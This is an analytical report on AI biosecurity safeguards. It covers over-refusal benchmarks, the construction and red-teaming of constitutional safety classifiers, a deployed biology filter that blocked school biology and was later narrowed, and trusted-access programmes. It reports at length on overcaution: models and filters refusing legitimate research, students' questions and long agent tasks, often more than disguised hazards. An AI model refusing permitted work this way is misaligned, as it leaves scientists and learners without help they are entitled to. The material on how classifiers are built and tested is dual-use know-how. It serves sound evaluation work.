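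The access-path study has a single author, and its main positive result comes from one provider's treatment of 47 matched pairs. Under a cautious method that assumes almost nothing about the data, the lower bound on the 55.3-point result is only 10.2 points. But Mahato fixed and timestamped the decision rules before collecting the data, and reported that most of the tests failed, so selective reporting is less of a worry than usual for a study of this size.

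### What remains in an edited answer

A filter that edits answers could in principle give scientists more than a refusal would. To show that such a filter works, a researcher has to check that it removed the hazardous detail and kept the useful explanation. Mahato tested whether language models could do this check.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini) judged pairs of answers that differed in a known way. In some pairs, one answer had an extra sentence that represented a kind of practical detail, such as an exact setting. In others, Mahato had removed or corrupted the correct answer. The models scored each answer on several qualities at once. They identified the direction of the change correctly in only 36% to 59% of cases, below the required 90%. On the quality it judged least accurately, each model was right in 0% to 22% of cases.

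Part of the problem was how Mahato had posed the question. When the judges considered one kind of detail at a time and said only whether an answer had more, less or the same amount of it, they agreed with the known change in 79% to 93% of cases. In a later experiment that did not let judges correct badly formatted output, this approach did best of the six tested but was right only 72% of the time.

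For safety, the inserted sentences contained placeholders instead of real biology. A judge might have ignored such a sentence because it gave nobody any practical help. The failure is therefore a reason not to rely on these judges to assess real hazardous content, but it doesn't prove that language models can't do it.

Because no judge qualified, Mahato reported no estimate of how much risk the edited answers still carried. RefusalBench also lacks such an estimate for its partial answers, and Weidener and colleagues have made studying the content of those answers the main goal for the benchmark's next version.

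## Research tasks carried out by AI agents: BioSecBench-Refusal

BioTIER and RefusalBench both consist of single questions. Biologists increasingly give AI agents whole tasks instead, supplying data files, a goal and the software needed. Wintermute and colleagues released BioSecBench-Refusal in July 2026 to test safeguards on such tasks. They found far more over-refusal than Marshall and colleagues had with BioTIER, and nearly every system refused legitimate research more often than disguised hazards.

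### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

Fourteen specialists wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks, on subjects from plant biology to virology. Of these, 61 are routine tasks, legitimate analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are hazardous tasks, fictional scenarios that look like research but conceal a danger. An agent can recognise the danger only by analysing the attached data.

An ideal agent might sometimes refuse a "routine" task, as Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge. According to LatchBio, the routine tasks have dual-use characteristics and range across all four biosafety levels, the scale that laboratories use to set precautions. A cautious developer could defend refusing some of them when the user is anonymous. The refusal rates on routine tasks therefore include some defensible refusals as well as mistakes.

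A language model needs agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to open files and run commands. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software and ran every task three times with each. They also used two framings, a direct one in which the agent had to do the task and another in which it had to judge whether an agent should accept or refuse the task on biosecurity grounds.

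### More refusals for ordinary research

In the direct framing, the 16 combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the most often on both. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones and so had a negative J, which is worse than refusing at random. The gap grew from biosafety level 1 to level 3, but level 4 had too few tasks to show whether it kept growing.

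Most refusals came from the provider's filter. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused only 4% after its own reasoning. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the combinations. It concludes that the wording of the request triggered both kinds of refusal, which would suggest that the filters took little account of the biology. Published work on pathogens is full of terms likely to trigger a filter, while the specialists who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided the obvious ones.

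The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. As with OR-Bench, it could also arise because developers with similar detectors chose different thresholds. The 16 combinations also aren't independent, because they come from only four companies and some models appear twice with different agent software.

The negative J values are better evidence, since a filter that could identify hazardous biology should not have refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones. But they also follow partly from the design. The specialists wrote hazardous tasks that a filter sensitive to wording would miss, and took the routine tasks from a literature whose wording would trigger it. The result shows that such filters make serious mistakes, both refusing legitimate work and allowing hazardous work. It can't show how often they do so in practice, because nobody knows what share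 of real misuse looks this innocent.

### Whether reasoning detects more

If filters respond only to the surface features of a request, an agent that examines the data might do better. The judging framing was meant to test this, but the filters blocked so many tasks that the models decided relatively few themselves. With one agent program, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the routine tasks in this framing, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the filter.

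GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary, and the improvement amounts to about one to three of the 46 tasks. The share of routine tasks that GPT-5.5 refused by its own reasoning rose from 4% to 20%. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to refuse in general, and refusals rose at least as much on legitimate tasks as on hazardous ones.

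A later model, Grok 4.6, provides stronger evidence. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026) reports that in LatchBio's tests, the model refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and went ahead with 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model tested exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio found that nearly all of these refusals came from Grok 4.6's own reasoning about a task's purpose, whereas for other companies' models, refusals came overwhelmingly from filters.

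Those figures give Grok 4.6 a J of 0.24. With so few tasks the margin of error is about 0.19, so the model probably does better than chance, but how much better is uncertain. It still refused more than a third of the routine tasks and failed to refuse about two in five hazardous ones. LatchBio found that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 performed significantly worse. Better reasoning may explain part of the improvement, but xAI also trains its models to infer intent and refuse accordingly, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

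LatchBio ranks systems by the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of hazardous tasks refused (r) and the share of routine tasks accepted (c):

score = 2rc / (r + c)

The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low, so a system can't score well by refusing everything or nothing. But a system that refused half of all tasks at random would score 50%. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 51.5% and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43.5%. The best score in July was therefore only 1.5 percentage points above that of random refusal. Grok 4.6 later averaged 62.1% across different agent software.

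### What one refusal costs an agent

A scientist whose question a service refuses loses one answer. An agent sends the provider many requests in the course of a task, because the result of each command goes back to the model, and a filter may check each one. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a share q of the steps, and any block ends the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is

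(1 − q)^n.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent finishes 90% of tasks with 10 steps, 61% with 50 steps and 13% with 200 steps. Real errors cluster in certain subjects, so fewer tasks would fail overall than the formula predicts, but people who work on those subjects would see most of their tasks fail. An error rate that is tolerable in a chat can therefore make an agent useless for long research tasks.

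LatchBio saw a similar pattern in 10,552 runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks. The service refused every long task. On a drug pharmacology benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Some of the refused work, such as assessing how genetic variants influence a patient's response to a drug, had no obvious connection to weapons.

Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most of these refusals came after the agent had started its analysis. The agent had run a median of only four commands, so little computing was wasted. The bigger loss is that the user doesn't get the result, and may not find out for some time that the agent stopped, since agents usually work unattended.

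How much a block reduces performance also depends on whether another model takes over the task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks in which the earlier Fable 5 triggered its safeguards on about 35% of tasks and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those it handed over, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that the fallback rescued some tasks that would otherwise have failed, while losing most of the stronger model's advantage.

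A service can also block one step and let the agent continue. xAI's service does this when it blocks the use of a tool, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues in *BioSecBench-Function*, a LatchBio test of how well agents interpret experimental data. Two filters with the same error rate can therefore cause agents to lose very different amounts of work.

Refusal rates also don't measure whether an agent can do the work. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues tested agents on 100 public-health tasks, such as identifying pathogens in sequencing data from wastewater. Two older Grok models never refused but got only 14% and 16% of their attempts right. GPT-5.5 with its best agent software refused 8% but got 47% right, which made it much more useful to a public-health laboratory than either Grok model.

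Refusals can still change which model ranks first when scores are close. On BioSecBench-Function, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 50.3% when Wang and colleagues excluded refused tasks. When they counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 ranked first with 44.1%.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters. Every rate in the table is for work that the test's designers considered legitimate, or at least mostly so:

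| Test | Legitimate work in the test | Unit | Refused by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Ordinary biology and close-to-boundary content | Question | 0–2% |
| BioSecBench-Surveillance | Public-health analysis of pathogen sequences | Agent task | 8% or 29%, depending on agent software |
| BioSecBench-Function | Interpretation of data on viruses, bacteria and toxins | Agent task | 31–32% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Published research, some of it dual-use | Agent task | 44% |
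| RefusalBench | Specialist protein research | Question | 58% |

OpenAI may have changed its filters between these tests, which could explain part of the variation. But such changes are unlikely to explain the full range, from almost nothing to more than half.

The disagreement probably comes mainly from the tests' different definitions of benign. BioTIER scores a refusal to help an ordinary user with dual-use methods as a success. Wintermute and colleagues include dual-use research among their routine tasks, so they score a similar refusal as a failure.

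Suppose a filter refuses 1% of requests about ordinary biology and 70% of requests about dual-use research. Its measured over-refusal rate will be 1% if the test's benign set contains only ordinary biology, but 42% if 60% of that set is dual-use research. The disagreement is then about policy on anonymous users, as it was with the two versions of Gemini's J.

However, dual-use content does not explain everything. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers practical methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of its questions, compared with 11–14% of BioTIER's benign prompts. Both tests consist of questions and come from SecureBio, so neither the use of agents nor a difference in outlook between organisations can explain the gap. It probably arises because BioTIER's benign prompts are more conceptual.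 If so, BioTIER is a poor guide to how often strict models refuse everyday laboratory questions.

The tests also differ in where the hazard is visible. It shows in the wording of a BioTIER prompt and in the protein named in a RefusalBench prompt, but only in the data in BioSecBench-Refusal. A filter that reads only the request therefore has a fair chance of catching the hazard in the first two tests and very little chance in the third. This is why the strictest Claude models refused about 95% of BioTIER's restricted prompts, while no combination refused more than 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards.

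Both situations probably occur. An inexperienced person might ask openly for something dangerous, and a more careful one would disguise the request. BioTIER provides no evidence about disguised requests, and BioSecBench-Refusal provides little about open ones. Marshall and colleagues describe BioSecBench-Refusal as mainly a test of agents' usefulness in multi-step research, and BioTIER as a test of whether a model withholds biological information when asked for it directly.

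These choices affect how much usefulness a model appears to lose by being safer. On BioTIER, GPT-5 refused far more of the restricted prompts than DeepSeek-V3.1 but hardly any more of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was stricter still, and refused about half a point more of the benign prompts than GPT-5 for each additional point of restricted prompts. Across the range of systems in BioSecBench-Refusal, each additional point of hazardous tasks refused came with roughly 1.1 points of routine tasks refused. A reader of the BioTIER results alone would conclude that most of the available safety requires almost no loss of usefulness, while the BioSecBench-Refusal results alone would suggest that the loss exceeds the gain.

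It also matters whether refusals are counted per step or per task, though perhaps less than it first seems. By the formula for long tasks, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of steps would stop 44% of tasks if each took about 58 steps. But on the biosecurity benchmarks, LatchBio found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals were almost immediate, so task length can't have caused them. GPT-5.5 also refused more often on RefusalBench, which consists of single questions, than on any of the agent tests. Length probably matters more in ordinary data analysis, where the blocks tended to come later.

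When a model is tested as an agent rather than with questions, its refusal rate can also depend on the agent program. Bhasin and colleagues found that OpenAI's models refused 27–29% of the surveillance tasks with one program and 8–9% with another. On BioSecBench-Function, GPT-5.5's refusal rate was almost the same with either program. On a spatial biology benchmark, Fable 5.1's refusal rate was 16.8% with one program and 49.3% with another. A refusal rate for "GPT-5.5 as an agent" therefore means little unless the agent program is named.

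The organisations behind the tests have different concerns, which may have influenced what they chose to measure. LatchBio and American Wetware created BioSecBench-Refusal. LatchBio sells agent software to biologists, and refusals make that software less useful. According to LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity*, it offers AI companies benchmarks, safety audits and identity checks on applicants, so it also has a commercial interest in better safeguards. In May 2026, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's authors, described daily work with leading models as "one of frustration". SecureBio, by contrast, exists to prevent biological catastrophes.

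None of this suggests that either group misreported its results. A provider's block is easy to verify, and every company's refusals went through the same procedure. The concerns are more likely to have affected the choice of tasks, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A better test would start from a random sample of biologists' real requests, like the earlier proposal for testing separability. It would include whole tasks as well as questions, so it would show whether the typical request resembles BioTIER's textbook questions or BioSecBench-Refusal's pathogen research. It would also report separate results for dual-use work and for trusted-access accounts, so that readers could apply their own view of who should get help with dual-use work.

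The researchers would also need to vary one feature at a time. They could present the same biology as a question and as a full task, each with one version where the hazard is obvious and another where it can be discovered only from the data. Comparing the four versions would show how much of the current disagreement comes from the use of agents and how much from concealment of the hazard. Every model would run with the same agent software, so that software differences don't distort the comparison.

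The best measure of usefulness is the share of tasks the agent finishes correctly, with refusals counted as failures. Developers would also find it easier to reduce the damage from blocks if they had a record of when each one occurred, which layer caused it and whether the agent could continue. Wang and colleagues already report several of these things for BioSecBench-Function, but that test has no matching set of hazardous tasks.

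The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. With 61 routine tasks, the margin of error on a refusal rate can reach 13 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take almost 400 tasks, and an equally precise estimate for virology would take almost 400 virology tasks.

A realistic sample of hazardous requests would be the hardest part to obtain. Specialists can invent disguised hazardous requests, but they can only guess how often real ones are disguised. AI companies have the best evidence in their records of what people asked and what the filters blocked, although misuse that nobody detected isn't marked as misuse in those records.

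## How a deployed biology filter was narrowed: Claude Fable 5

Benchmarks can measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests, but they seldom show whether the developer blocked them by mistake or on purpose. The history of Claude Fable 5 helps distinguish the two because Anthropic explained what it changed when it narrowed the model's biology filter in August 2026.

### From written rules to a working filter

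Anthropic trains its safety classifiers from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which has roughly five steps:

1. Write the rules. The developers list categories of permitted and restricted content in plain language, and call the list a constitution. A constitution against chemical weapons might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring controlled chemicals.
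2. Generate examples. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with answers to them. The developers translate and reword these examples for variety, then add harmless conversations and simulated attacks.
3. Train the classifier. A language model learns from the examples to predict whether a request or an answer is harmful. It can score an answer while the main model is still writing it, so the service can stop partway through.
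4. Choose the threshold. The developers try many settings and keep the one that catches the most attacks within a fixed limit on false positives.
5. Attack the result. People outside the team try to defeat the finished system, usually for a reward.

For the fourth step, Sharma and colleagues allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They allowed five points on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Such a limit protects specialists only if the test conversations include enough of their questions.

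A developer can also place the boundary so that the filter blocks some content that is very likely benign, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. The margin gives some protection against hazardous requests that look milder than they are, but it also keeps some people from getting answers to harmless questions close to the boundary.

The rules about permitted content matter as much as the rules about restricted content. When Sharma and colleagues included examples from the permitted categories in the training data, the filter's resistance to attack improved by over 40%. Without them, the classifier was worse at distinguishing harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry. In early experiments, the team also listed topics that a classifier had wrongly blocked, added them to the constitution as permitted categories, and retrained it, which reduced false positives. Anthropic did something very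 similar with Fable 5 in 2026.

### Refusals and computing cost on ordinary traffic

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it would have been useless as a product.

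The team then expanded the permitted categories, made the training examples more varied and reset the thresholds. The improved filter covered the same subject matter but refused only about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks recorded against the prototype, which suggests that the detector itself improved and that the new thresholds don't explain the whole change. The gain in robustness is less certain than the drop in refusals, because those attacks were designed to beat the prototype.

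Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on Claude.ai and 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Its effect on chemistry was much larger than that average:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the chemical weapons filter |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from ordinary chatbot users | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions | 1.5% |
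| Chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems | 26% |

(The first two figures exclude refusals the model made by itself.) The filter therefore blocked a quarter of the expert-level questions, even though almost no ordinary user would notice it. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. They concluded that the small classifier had learned too little to assess difficult chemistry correctly, and that the problem would shrink as classifiers improved.

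Larger classifiers require more computation, a problem the next version of the system addressed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screened every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that requires almost no extra computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, which considered the request and the answer together. This used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

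Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new one reduced refusals by about a third. The rest of the 87% drop must come from other differences between the 2025 and 2026 systems, such as how the teams set the thresholds. The gains in computational efficiency and robustness were much larger. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

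Scientists may have gained less than other users. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of queries were about biology and all the flags were on those queries, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology query in 20 was blocked.

Even so, by January 2026 Anthropic had a filter that took little compute to run, was hard to defeat and went almost unnoticed by most users. It covered a narrow range of weapons-related content, and five months later the company decided that this was no longer enough.

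### The launch in June

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Anthropic added classifiers that sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic said it went beyond the older filter because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for highly risky biological research, and because models had become better at real scientific work.

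As an example of the second, Anthropic cited a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry the genes in some gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Fable 5's underlying model outperformed specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained it for the task. The skill is valuable in gene therapy, but Anthropic feared someone could also apply it to dangerous viruses.

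In the model's system card, a document on its testing and risks, Anthropic (2026) explains the first reason more precisely by distinguishing two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached the lower level. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on new weapons.

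These two dangers require different filters. A novice who wants a known weapon has to ask about it at some point, and a narrow filter has a fair chance of detecting the question. An expert team would ask for help with virology or protein design, and its requests might look the same as a pharmaceutical company's. To deny such a team the model's help, a filter has to cover ordinary research, at least until the developer can check who is asking.

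That reasoning explains a block on research but not a block on school biology. Anthropic explained the second block in the system card, writing that it had put the classifiers' coverage and robustness first to launch sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology, and it includes all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biology. It shows that the filter didn't affect most customers, but it can't show how often biologists triggered it.

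In Anthropic's own apps, flagged questions fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically, and the user received a notice. Software developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that most independent evaluators connected to Fable 5 directly, so their flagged questions often got no answer.

### Blocks on school biology

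*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, gives the best available figures on how the launch filter treated elementary questions. The test put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 in each of eight subjects, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same way. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
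| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The filter blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%) across the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The test is small and covers one configuration at one time. The author emphasises that the filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, but with 15 questions in each subject, a difference of four could easily be chance. The test does show that the filter blocked most of the high-school biology questions, and that its errors were sharply confined to biology and related subjects, which an overall rate of 36% would hide.

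Users reported the same thing less systematically. The US government had restricted access to the model on 12 June with an export-control order, and Anthropic took it offline until about the end of the month. When it returned, people posted screenshots of the filter flagging questions about mitochondria, how caterpillars turn into butterflies, and the main unanswered questions in cancer research. NDTV Profit (2026) collected these complaints and quoted the notice users saw, which called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that some sessions stopped mid-task.

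Screenshots can't show how often the filter flagged harmless requests, since people post the absurd refusals rather than the ordinary answers. But the notice confirms that Anthropic expected the filter to flag safe and routine work.

### The critics' case

Most complaints were about particular refusals. In June, an anonymous biologist made a more general case in the essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology has to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, all of which governments regulate. The biologist replies that people remember the regulations that lasted and forget the bad ones, such as the old US controls that classed cryptography as a munition.

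The biologist also accuses Anthropic of misunderstanding biology, arguing that progress depends on slow experiments with living systems, which more intelligence does little to speed up. If that is right, a model would help a weapons maker less than Anthropic fears. The biologist also worries that a government that took the company's warnings seriously might require every developer to adopt a filter like Fable 5's.

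It is reasonable to ask for evidence, and Anthropic has provided only some. Its system card describes what the model can do but doesn't show how likely anyone is to cause an outbreak with it. But nobody can produce direct evidence of a catastrophe before it happens, so a strict burden of proof would rule out almost any precaution against a new one.

The argument that slow experiments hold biology back implies that a filter on a language model does less to protect the public, but also less to hinder science. Yet the essay says such models could greatly speed up the discovery of new therapies. If they could help medicine that much, they could probably also give significant help to a skilled team with a harmful purpose.

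The worry about precedent is better founded, though it applies more to legislation than to the filter itself. A legal requirement modelled on the launch version could have lasted for years, whereas a company can loosen its own filter within weeks.

Anthropic answered the complaints by saying that the alternative to a broad filter was a later release. This is persuasive as a comparison of those two options, since biologists could not have used Fable 5 for biology in June either way. But the broad filter caused some problems that a delay would not have, such as tasks that stopped halfway and uncertainty about which questions would get through.

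The reply is less convincing on why the filter was so imprecise at first. Anthropic had been working on safeguards for models of this class for months, and its own researchers had reported in 2025 that describing harmless content in detail reduces false positives. The company may well have spent that time making the filter hard to defeat, which it says was its first priority, but that choice partly caused the imprecision.

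### The August rewrite

In early August, about eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version. Its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then produced new training data from the revised rules. In the company's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now expect answers about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

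If the new classifier still blocks everything harmful or dual-use that the old one blocked, then at least 85% of the fallbacks at launch were for questions that Anthropic did not intend to keep restricting. Most of the early loss, measured by blocked requests, therefore came from the original filter's imprecision, and eight weeks of work removed that loss. This strongly supports the view that usefulness is often lost because safeguards are crude.

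But the company has described the 85% figure inconsistently. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is accurate, fallbacks for biology as a whole fell by less than 85%. Either way, the improvement mainly benefited patients, students and doctors.

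The calculation also depends on the new classifier catching as much as the old one. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally" trigger for harmful content and dual-use research. The announcement gives no detection rate from before or after the change, and the difference could be important. Suppose the launch filter blocked 72% of harmless questions, as in the exam test, and hazardous requests scored three standard deviations higher on average, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Anthropic could then have cut those false positives by 85% just by raising the threshold, but the share of hazardous requests missed would have risen from about 0.02% to about 4%.

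There are reasons to think Anthropic did better than that. It changed the training data as well as the boundary, and Sharma and colleagues had found that detailed rules about harmless content make a filter more robust at a given rate of false positives. But readers of the announcement must take the safety half of the claim on trust. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing both versions' scores on the same set of hazardous requests, without revealing the requests.

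### Research that stayed blocked

The new classifier still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To a vaccine researcher, these rerouted requests are false positives, but the classifier is following its rules, so training it to follow them better would not help the researcher.

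Anthropic kept this policy when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) repeats the earlier assessment that it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about the second judgement and kept the same biological safeguards. In LatchBio's runs of Fable 5.1, the service refused every long biology task, which shows how fully research remained blocked after the August rewrite.

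In cybersecurity, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to write code that exploits them. In biology, by contrast, the company made the filter more precise but did not open research to general users.

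The reductions also had a commercial motive. Customers had complained about interventions in general, and the founder of one company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Virologists can put less of this pressure on a developer than students and office workers can, because there are far fewer of them, so their complaints alone are less likely to get their restrictions lifted.

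How much researchers lose depends on the gap between the two models, which can change quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research, Anthropic measured 25% for Fable 5 and 29% for Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. A scientist whom the filter sent to Opus 5 in August may therefore have lost little. Fable 5.1 then scored 53%, far above Opus 5. These scores are only a rough guide for biologists, because the test covers other sciences and Anthropic ran it with the safeguards on.

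Results from Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, indicate more directly what the filter withholds. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind to targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Across the 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Molecular design is among the subjects the filter still blocks for everyone else.

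Anthropic offers these researchers a verification programme that gives approved life scientists access to Mythos 5.1. The arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the service still routes many biology queries to less capable models, and that teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards. A professional biologist's access to the strongest model now depends much more on whether Anthropic approves them than on how accurately a classifier judges their questions.

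## Giving verified scientists more access

With trusted access, a company considers who is asking, where they work and who supervises them. It may then be right to answer a vaccine laboratory's question and refuse the same question from an anonymous account.

### Why the right answer depends on who asks

Suppose that one request in 10,000 on some dual-use subject is misuse, and that aiding misuse is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate request. Under the decision rule introduced earlier, the threshold for blocking is a misuse probability of about one in 100,000, so a developer who knows nothing else should block the subject for everyone.

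Suppose a verification programme approves 80% of the legitimate scientists who apply but only 4% of the people who intend harm. Misuse is then about 20 times rarer among approved users, or roughly one request in 200,000. That is below the threshold, so the developer should answer approved users' requests. If aiding misuse were a million times as bad, the misuse rate would exceed the threshold even among approved users, which is roughly why BioTIER's catastrophe tier stays closed to verified scientists.

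Verifying that a user is a scientist also changes the estimated harm from refusing or answering. Refusing a virologist's question probably sets back research more than refusing a curious layperson's, which is a reason to answer. But a virologist with a laboratory could also do more harm with the answer, so the programmes check the institution's oversight as well as the person's identity.

### From application to withdrawal

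The contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are detailed enough to follow an applicant through the whole process:

1. Application. An organisation describes itself and the research it wants to do. Whoever submits the form must have authority to act for the organisation, and a false statement is a material breach of contract.
2. Checks. OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity and affiliation, and considers whether the research fits the institution's mission. It can demand more documents at any time, including after approval.
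3. Looser safeguards. The organisation may use the models for the purposes OpenAI approved, which can include vaccine development, genomics, biosafety work and supervised teaching.
4. Monitoring. The organisation has to review periodically who has access, provide a way to report misconduct, and name someone responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.
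5. Withdrawal. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or attach new conditions.

Some safeguards remain after approval. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements. Under the scheme, approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weaponisation, and OpenAI continues to watch for abuse.

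Monitoring can conflict with commercial secrecy, since a drug company may not want anyone else to store data about its unpublished molecules. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure instead. According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, the customer then carries out any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves the organisation whose staff might misuse the model to examine the alerts.

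How much approval helps depends on how far the company loosens the safeguards. Anthropic has published figures for its three-tier cybersecurity programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations under each of several settings. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, 4 attempts succeeded, and with the middle tier, 34 did. The lowest tier is meant for defensive work, so Anthropic probably intended the low score. Scientists could use similar figures for biology to judge whether approval is worth the paperwork.

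### How the companies' arrangements compare

OpenAI has one access route for ordinary biology research and another for work that needs its most capable biology models. Anthropic has one programme, which gives approved users the same model as everyone else but with different safeguards. Google DeepMind appears to work mainly through partnerships.

| Arrangement | What approved users get | Who can get it |
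|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a legitimate research purpose |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's most capable models for biology | Organisations doing frontier life-sciences research |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2 | Vetted life scientists and their organisations |
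| Google DeepMind's bioresilience programme | Research collaborations, with model access for some partners | Governments, scientists and biosecurity groups |

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In late May it added Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness and extends access to government partners, according to Hindustan Times. The published terms for OpenAI's general biology programme list no eligible or excluded countries.

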